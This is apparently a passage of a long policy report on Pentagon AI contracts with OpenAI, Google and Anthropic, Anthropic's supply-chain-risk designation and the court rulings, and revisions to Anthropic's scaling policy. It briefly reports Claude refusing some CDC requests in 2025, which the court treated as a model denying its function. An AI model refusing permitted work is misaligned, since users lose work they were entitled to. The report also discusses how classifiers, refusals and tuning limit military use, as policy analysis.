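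OpenAI says it could stop a military use of its technology by terminating the contract, as with any other contract. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, doubts it is that simple. She has written that a federal contractor usually cannot terminate a contract over a government breach, although an "other transaction" agreement may give it broader rights. OpenAI has not published its termination clause.

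### Commercially bought data about Americans

In an analysis that thezvi reproduces, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, imagines an agency that buys location and travel records from a data broker and asks a model which people in Tulsa went to a mosque and then booked a trip to New York. The purchase is legal, as Amodei had pointed out. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that using AI to analyze huge amounts of such data may in effect be mass surveillance.

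A clause allowing all lawful uses, with no exceptions, would permit the search. Anthropic's prohibition on "domestic mass surveillance" would probably rule it out, at least if the agency ran many such searches, but the term has no standard meaning in American law and nobody outside the negotiations has seen a definition. Google's sentence is also ambiguous, because the words "without appropriate human oversight and control" may apply only to autonomous weapons or to surveillance as well. If they apply to both, mass surveillance would be acceptable with an analyst in charge.

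OpenAI's text of February 27 would not clearly have stopped the search. The March 2 sentences seem to prohibit it, since they mention commercially acquired information. Carson thought they would improve on current law if the department applied them in good faith. He then imagined himself as an "evil" general counsel looking for a way around them. The contract cites FISA, which defines surveillance roughly as intercepting communications, so the department could argue that analyzing records it has bought is not surveillance. He found "tracking" and "monitoring" harder to explain away, but suggested that both imply watching someone over time, which a single search does not do. He also thought a hostile lawyer could exploit the odd phrase "the Department understands", which the contract uses instead of simply prohibiting the conduct.

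This reading strains the text. The parties specifically mentioned commercial data, and judges are reluctant to adopt an interpretation that makes a phrase pointless. But a judge would only get the case if OpenAI discovered the search and was willing to confront a large customer over it. Otherwise, only the department's own lawyers have to find Carson's argument persuasive.

The word "intentionally" leaves another gap, because searches aimed at foreigners can also return Americans' data. Tech Policy Press asked what OpenAI thinks counts as mass domestic surveillance and whether it thinks the law now permits any. OpenAI reported that the department considers such surveillance illegal. Yet Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic over such surveillance implied that some of it is lawful. The two positions are compatible only if the department defines mass domestic surveillance more narrowly than Anthropic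 did.

### A person who approves the target

In this case a model sorts through drone video and intelligence reports, ranks possible targets and recommends which to strike, and an officer approves each one. None of the four labs' known terms clearly forbids this. Anthropic's prohibition covers weapons without a human in the kill chain, and here the officer is that human. OpenAI's contract bars the system from directing weapons "independently". Google's sentence mentions target selection, but only when it happens without appropriate human oversight.

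The department plans something close to this case. Agent Network, one of the projects in Hegseth's memorandum, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Such agents could do most of the target selection while a person formally makes the final decision.

The directive that OpenAI's contract cites may not help either. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dated January 25, 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It applies only to weapon systems, so whether it covers a program that only recommends targets depends on how the department classifies the program. The department can more easily leave out an analyst's software in a data center than a drone.

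In practice, human control depends on how much judgment the person exercises. An officer with an hour and access to the underlying intelligence can reject a bad recommendation, but one with a long list to clear may approve whatever appears on the screen. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, arguing that an operator without at least a few seconds to think approves recommendations without judging them. An officer could follow that rule and still approve hundreds of targets an hour. Still, the rule is more specific than anything in the published contract language, which sets no minimum time, required evidence or limit on decisions per person for "human control" or "appropriate" oversight.

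Labs and the department can therefore sincerely agree that a human must remain in control while having very different procedures in mind. On paper, both of Anthropic's prohibitions are stricter than the other labs' terms, but the labs differ little on targeting with human approval.

### If the Pentagon rewrites its weapons directive

OpenAI wrote that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that the department would have to follow current standards even if it later relaxed them. This would be a valuable protection, since the department can revise Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress.

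The published wording supports the claim only in part. One sentence cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, and requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, so it could reasonably preserve the 2023 testing rules. But the sentence on human control refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires", with no date. If the department dropped a requirement for human control, the contract would most naturally be read as dropping it too. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post that drew on legal advice, rejected the idea that "lawful" would mean lawful on the day of signing, because contracts do not usually work that way. Another clause may freeze the rules, but Lawfare noted that the public cannot check this without the full agreement.

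Even a perfect freeze would preserve a flexible standard, because the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve every strike, and "appropriate" human judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive requires senior officials to review new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but Breaking Defense noted that the deputy secretary can waive either review "in cases of urgent military need". People also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and so about what the rules cover. For this reason, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* in July that the directive's definitions should be updated.

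Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, ordering Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published a revision by early December. The new version could be stricter, since Trump asked for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises government contractors, thought it could instead radically change the American approach to AI in warfare.

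Anthropic's prohibition would have survived any such revision because it did not depend on the directive. Google's reported sentence probably would not limit the department much, since the department would have new grounds for deciding what oversight is appropriate. Congress could set a minimum standard for all the companies at once. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defense bill, finished in June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department could then no longer abolish the standard by itself, though it would still have a good deal of freedom to interpret it.

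### Can technical controls do better than contract terms?

OpenAI mainly defends its agreement by arguing that critics pay too much attention to the wording. It argued that other labs had reduced their technical safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. Its own agreement lets it run the models and the filters around them itself. It supplies the models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone). The company also promised not to provide versions without safety training.

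A contract term has an effect only after somebody notices a violation and is willing to act on it. A classifier can block a request before the model answers, even if the person making the request disagrees with the lab about the law. Cloud-only supply is also a real obstacle to one kind of autonomous weapon, because a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its communications can't depend on a distant data center.

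The cloud condition is much less of an obstacle to the other disputed uses, because a model in a data center can still analyze purchased data or draw up a target list. Anthropic reportedly thought the condition made no difference, since its models would always have run in the cloud. According to thezvi, Anthropic already had refusals, classifiers and engineers in place, which would make the contrast OpenAI draws with Anthropic misleading.

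The legal critics' more serious objection is that a lab can't safely filter out a use unless the contract forbids that use. If the contract allows all lawful purposes, blocking a lawful request may put the lab in breach. Some people in the talks reportedly believed this, which would explain why both sides fought so hard over wording. OpenAI has written that it has "full discretion" over its safeguards, but none of the contract language it has published mentions classifiers, cloud-only supply or engineers. The closest it comes is a reference to "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

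The March 2 sentences therefore help OpenAI's technical case as well as its legal one. Because they mention commercial data, OpenAI can use its own reading of the text to justify a filter that catches such searches. Even if Carson's hostile lawyer had the better legal argument, the department would still have to get past the filter or demand its removal.

Some evidence suggests that the department wants fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an amended version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, released to The Intercept, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI answered that this was a draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The records are confusing. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and no document it received was marked "draft".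 Another document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an amendment with the same version number. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version containing the phrase was the signed one, then told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard that.

Outsiders can't tell who is right until the government releases an undisputed final text. But OpenAI says the department proposed the phrase. A buyer that asks for minimal refusals is likely to ask again when a filter blocks its work, and Google has reportedly agreed in advance to help when that happens.

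Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 puts more pressure on OpenAI's approach. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* took this to mean that a company could no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own. A broad reading could also cover classifiers that block requests, or updates that make them stricter. A narrower reading would cover only shutdowns and secret changes, not filters the government accepted when it signed the contract. The memorandum does not itself rewrite contracts, but Crowell & Moring expects officials to turn it into contract requirements.

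Agencies must also seek to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including those on which the companies are subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. A lab that kept blocking lawful requests would therefore risk losing its contract as well as the dispute, so "full discretion" gives a lab less protection than it did in February.

OpenAI's March 2 additions appear to be the last change to any of these contracts whose wording a lab has published, but the department has since used the models more widely. On August 31 it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, where Google's Gemini was already available (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Eleven days later, officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October and described early deployments of frontier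 models tuned for the military (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Tuning can change which requests a model refuses without changing a contract or an outside filter. The public contract excerpts don't indicate who decides what the tuned models will refuse.

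## What refusal cost Anthropic, and what the courts decided

The department was moving its classified work off Claude because Anthropic had refused the all-lawful-uses clause. Until then, the department had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and one of the department's security agencies had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government disputed few of these facts.

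In the fall of 2025, the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet do either kind of work safely and repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

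### From the ultimatum to the removal order

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency.

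Hegseth also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies to supply what national defense needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions. Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Arguing that a product can be both indispensable and unreliable would not resolve the contradiction, because that would be a reason to secure the supply, which Hegseth chose to cut off.

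Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

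Michael wrote the justification after the announcement, on March 2, the next business day. His four-page memorandum contains the department's entire risk analysis. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dated this order March 5, but the appeals court dated it March 6.

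### The fear of a supplier that changes its model

Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation if it thought the department had crossed the company's red lines. The department would then depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

He pointed to an incident involving the January 3 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports in the court record, which Bot Mutiny summarizes, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology there. Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. The government also cited Claude's refusal of some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and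 Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic's evidence showed that a model doesn't change once the company delivers it to the department, and that Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. In his declaration a week later, Michael dropped his earlier claim and discussed only the risk from new versions.

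That risk is harder to dismiss. Anthropic trains every version of Claude, and nobody can fully inspect what training has done to a model. But the same is true of every frontier lab, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors', arguing instead that it could no longer trust the company. At the appeals court hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

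Anthropic's sworn declarations, which the government did not rebut, describe weaker controls under its old contract than the classifiers and monitoring that the blogger thezvi had reported. The military version of Claude recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and nothing in that system could intervene. Aside from any refusals trained into the model, the company relied on the department to keep its word. So Anthropic had much less of a "veto power" over operations than Hegseth claimed, and its prohibitions gave the public less protection than they seemed to.

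### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws with similar names for the risk but different definitions of it.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense law that Congress drafted in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
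| What the agency may do | Exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems | Bar contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Who gets notice first | Congressional committees | The supplier, except in urgent cases |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome so far | Lin set the designation aside on August 27 | The court upheld the exclusion, 2–1, on September 25 |

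The last two rows explain why two courts ruled. The 2018 law sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and bars other courts from hearing them. The older law doesn't, so Anthropic could challenge the designation made under it, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, in federal court in San Francisco. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

The courts soon reached different results. On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the orders before her. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. In its order, quoted by MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. So contractors still could not use Claude in their work for the department. But the administration removed the labels that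 Lin had blocked and cleared the way for other government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

### Lin's ruling of August 27

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked, but found that the government had gone much further to punish the company for its public criticism.

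Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the orders, and whether the government would have issued them anyway. Hegseth had denounced the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press. The government answered that it would have issued the orders because of Anthropic's refusal alone. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without any official calling them a supply-chain risk. The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. By that reasoning, Anthropic would have faced the orders even if it had accepted the clause.

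The point about the two years is not very strong, because the department first demanded the clause in the fall of 2025. Its earlier tolerance shows little about how it would have treated a quiet refusal. Hegseth also tied the designation to refusal two days before Amodei's public statement, although the press had already been covering the dispute for weeks. The breadth of the orders is better evidence of punishment. A disagreement over a military contract does not explain why Trump excluded Anthropic from agencies with no national security role, or why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with it. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban.

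Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet the older law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Congress wanted to stop covert acts such as hacking and hidden malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In her view, a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

The department also broke its own procedures. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead. The record contains no discussion of what less drastic measures officials had considered. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, since it could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it controlled models already in use.

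Lin concluded that the department's security rationale was a pretext. Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" two days before telling Amodei that they were close to a deal. In April, according to news reports Lin cited, the NSA and NASA began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model. But Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

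### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that Claude fell within the broader 2018 definition. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could therefore "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. They assumed that the company's intentions were noble but thought them irrelevant because, as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

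The majority rejected Anthropic's argument that it has no kill switch for the same reason, since the department will need newer models and Anthropic shapes each one in training. It also concluded that Hegseth did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude to look for a milder remedy, because he could reasonably prefer "a clean break". The majority found that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm, because the department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, the company responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his decision.

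On free speech, the majority held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion about motive from many of the same events. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion under the 2018 law, while Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contain the insults and the broadest prohibitions. The majority had "no quarrel" with her on the older statute.

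In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that the law covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. By her reading, Anthropic fell outside the definition. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* mistakenly says she placed it inside.

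The statute's wording partly supports each side. Courts often read a general word at the end of a list as covering the same kind of thing as the specific words before it, which favors Henderson. But Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list. It also wrote "any person" in 2018 where the earlier law has "adversary", and "manipulate" where that law has "subvert". Those choices suggest it wanted a broader law. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words describe different threats.

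The stronger objection to the majority's reading is its consequences. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons. If training a model to refuse is manipulation whatever the motive, a secretary could declare any of these labs a risk. The secretary would still have to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted a preference for a clean break as enough to meet the second requirement, so that requirement may do little to restrain a determined secretary.

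### Where the appeals stand

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, as Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports.

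By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that day that it would, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin over motive give the full court further reasons to take the case.

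The government appealed Lin's temporary order on April 2. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused that appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal of Lin's August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit. WIRED expected years of appeals in both cases.

Anthropic has to win both cases to be eligible as a defense supplier again, because either designation alone would exclude it. Even if it wins both, the department would not have to buy from it.

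### Estimating the cost

The most visible loss is the Pentagon award of July 2025, though even its maximum value was small compared with the company's revenue. It is unclear how much of the award Anthropic has lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended. Lin credited her temporary order with keeping them in place.

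Anthropic lost civilian business in the weeks before she stepped in. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies stopped using Claude within days of Trump's post. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the orders meant for them, and investors raised similar concerns.

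The company's estimate was much larger. Anthropic told Lin that if the orders took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the department, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had an interest in a high figure, though the government did not rebut it. The estimate assumed that Anthropic could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors. Lin has blocked most of those restrictions, leaving the exclusion from the department's own work, and the estimate gives no separate figure for the revenue lost to that exclusion.

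A loss of several billion dollars would have crippled Anthropic in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 its revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year. On November 19 the company sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, and the first day's closing price valued it at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors paid that price knowing that the D.C. Circuit had upheld the exclusion, so they evidently did not expect it to ruin the company.

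But these figures can't show what refusal cost, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned or been worth without the dispute. Anthropic's share price reflects expected profits from all its customers, most of whom have nothing to do with the military. The price may include a discount for the risk of further conflict with the government, or a premium if the refusal improved the company's reputation. It also swings widely for other reasons. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45 percent above it by December 4.

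They also don't show what would have happened without a judge. Lin blocked the broadest orders after a month, so Anthropic's growth since then is evidence of how a lab fares when it refuses with legal protection. The government can also pressure a lab in other ways, such as through the export controls it applied to Anthropic's models in June. A lab that grew more slowly, or sold mostly to the government, might not have survived long enough to win in court.

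Besides revenue, Anthropic lost whatever influence it had as a supplier over how the military uses AI. The department replaced Claude with models from companies that had accepted looser terms. The refusal kept Anthropic out of uses it objected to, but the department could still pursue them with another company's model.

### Did the other labs agree voluntarily?

If the government punishes one lab for refusing, the agreements that other labs sign afterwards may be less than voluntary. Anthropic's petition makes a related point, that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. The argument has four premises:

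1. A company agrees less than voluntarily if it does so partly to avoid a penalty beyond the loss of the sale.
2. The government imposed such a penalty on Anthropic for refusing.
3. Other labs knew this and could expect the same treatment.
4. That expectation affected what they agreed to.

The first premise counts only penalties beyond the lost sale, so it already allows for the main objection, which is that a buyer may always choose another supplier. Anthropic had no right to the department's business, and if another lab accepts a customer's terms because it wants the sale, that is ordinary commerce, however large the customer. Amodei accepted that the department could change suppliers when he offered to help it switch, and Lin's orders left it free to do so.

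The objection therefore succeeds only if the government did no more than take its business elsewhere. The exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld is a borderline case. A buyer can specify what goes into the things it buys, and a ban on Claude in defense contracts might count as such a specification. But the department could have imposed the ban through its contracts or ordinary procurement rules, without formally declaring an American company a danger to national security. The government's other actions went well beyond a buyer's choice. A private customer cannot order government agencies to stop buying from a company, threaten it with criminal consequences or compel it to supply a product. Nor does a private customer normally forbid its other suppliers to do unrelated business with the company. So the second premise holds even if the D.C. Circuit is right.

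The third premise is also well supported. Trump and Hegseth announced the orders on social media, and Amodei had made Hegseth's threats public the day before. Lin observed that a public example works by deterring others, and that the likely audience was other AI companies and defense contractors. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment. Henderson thought Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, one of those associations, had backed Anthropic in court and complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling has increased uncertainty for contractors.

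There is much less evidence for the fourth premise. Several labs had loosened their rules on military use in 2024 and early 2025, before anyone threatened them in public. On February 24, Hegseth said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If he was right, that suggests some were willing before the ultimatum. OpenAI signed on February 27, so fear could have affected its brief talks only near the end. On March 2, it got another limit on surveillance, which a badly frightened company might not have asked for. Google's deal became public in April, when every lab knew what had happened to Anthropic, and its terms are weaker than OpenAI's. That fits the argument, but Google was one of the labs that had already loosened their rules.

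No lab has said it signed out of fear, and a lab that had done so would have good reason to keep quiet. The four premises therefore don't prove that any particular lab signed unwillingly, but they make the agreements signed after February 24 poor evidence of willingness, since an eager lab and a frightened one would both have signed. The policy changes of 2024 and 2025 are better evidence of willingness because, like the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's early army work, they came before any known threat.

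Anthropic's later success does not settle the matter either, because a lab deciding in spring 2026 could not know that Lin's rulings would hold for the rest of the year or that Anthropic would be worth $1.75 trillion in November. It did know that Anthropic expected to lose billions. The labs' draft contracts from the weeks around February 27 would be the best test of the fourth premise. If a lab asked for prohibitions like Anthropic's before the designation and dropped them afterwards, the threat probably worked.

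## Whether governments strengthen testing and release rules

The US government punished Anthropic for limiting what a customer could do with its models. Governments can also use their power over researchers to make them more careful, as American biologists found in the 1970s.

### How grants enforced the recombinant DNA rules

By the early 1970s, biologists could splice DNA from one organism into another to make recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered microbe might spread disease, since *E. coli*, the bacterium they used most, can live in people. In 1974 a panel of scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), their main funder, to arrange guidelines. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with physical and biological barriers in place.

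The NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976. They prohibited some experiments and set containment levels for the rest, the strictest of which required laboratories with airlocks and protective clothing. NIH (1976) announced that the rules would govern its own laboratories and those of its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors, and that they were stricter than those scientists had agreed to at Asilomar.

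No statute backed these rules. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, preferred guidelines to a law because the agency could revise them more easily. Scientists followed them partly out of professional obligation and partly because they feared losing their grants, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

That fear was realistic. In his foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the ethicist LeRoy Walters points out that most of the money for this research was federal. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorization to treat two patients with recombinant DNA, one in Israel and one in Italy. Because he still needed American grants, the NIH could punish him for work he did abroad. It penalized his existing grants and limited his ability to get new ones for three years.

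The rules bound only government-funded research. Critics had warned about this limit at a public hearing in 1976, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, Johnson (1982) reported that other federal agencies had adopted the rules for the research they funded and that most companies had decided to comply voluntarily. Congress considered at least a dozen bills to regulate the research and passed none.

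The National Library of Medicine's history states instead that federal agencies used their regulatory powers to force the few private laboratories to comply. Johnson's account is probably more reliable, because she wrote while Congress was still considering the question and Walters also describes Genentech and Eli Lilly submitting proposals voluntarily. But a drug company had good reason to volunteer, because it would later need federal approval for its products.

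The NIH has since narrowed the gap. An institution that takes any federal money for recombinant DNA research must now follow the guidelines in all such research, including privately funded projects, as *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains. A company that takes no federal money still doesn't have to follow them.

The NIH also relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. In 1981, after years of experiments without a harmful accident, it exempted research with the *E. coli* strain used in about 80 percent of studies. Some of the scientists who had called for caution in the 1970s now wanted to turn the remaining rules into a voluntary code, but the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

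Grant conditions influence only those who need the grant. The largest frontier labs depend little on government money, so frontier labs resemble the private companies of 1976 more than the university biologists. A government that wants to make such a lab more careful needs another source of power over it.

### Why Anthropic loosened its safety framework

For several years, most rules for testing and releasing models came from the labs' own safety frameworks. In the first version of its framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a more dangerous level of capability before adequate safeguards were ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable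 levels".

Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger one level in advance, explaining that capabilities do not naturally come in such levels. In May it decided that its current security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a technical reason, that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a model into answering than to steal it. Anthropic put that standard into effect the same month, which might lead a skeptic to suspect that it could not meet the stricter version, though the dates alone don't establish this. Neither explanation mentions competitors or the government.

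The rewrite of February 24, 2026 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer promises that Anthropic will meet the industry-wide standard on its own. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has a clear lead or every competitor near the frontier can already make such a case. The promise doesn't apply in a close race with a competitor that can't make that case, which is when a lab would be most tempted to cut back on safety.

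Anthropic must now also publish a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, outside experts with no financial interest in the company must review it, and they can publish their criticisms. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. For example, a laboratory trial of whether models help people with biology took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. The second was that some of the safeguards it would eventually need were too hard for one company to provide. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and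 would probably require help from the national security community. The third reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate".

The policy emphasizes competition most. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But the company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast. Anthropic also openly admitted difficulty, which was a more immediate cause. In this account, the government contributed by failing to regulate, not by demanding a looser framework.

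Anthropic published the new policy, along with a first risk report, on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The ultimatum probably didn't prompt them, since it concerned use restrictions and Anthropic can hardly have written such long documents in a day. The dispute had been going on for months and may have had some influence, but nothing in the published documents shows that it did.

Someone at Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. That is a fair reading of the text, but a promise that lapses when competitors ignore it gives the public little protection from a race. Anthropic also did not argue that the danger had fallen, whereas the NIH relaxed its rules because experiments had gone well for years.

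Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it could still pause in cases the policy did not cover. In July it stopped guaranteeing all regular staff access to the full risk report and instead guaranteed access to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. It also narrowed its threshold for AI that automates research. A model would not cross the threshold if AI progress continued at a constant rate, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic said it made this change because the threshold was difficult to define.

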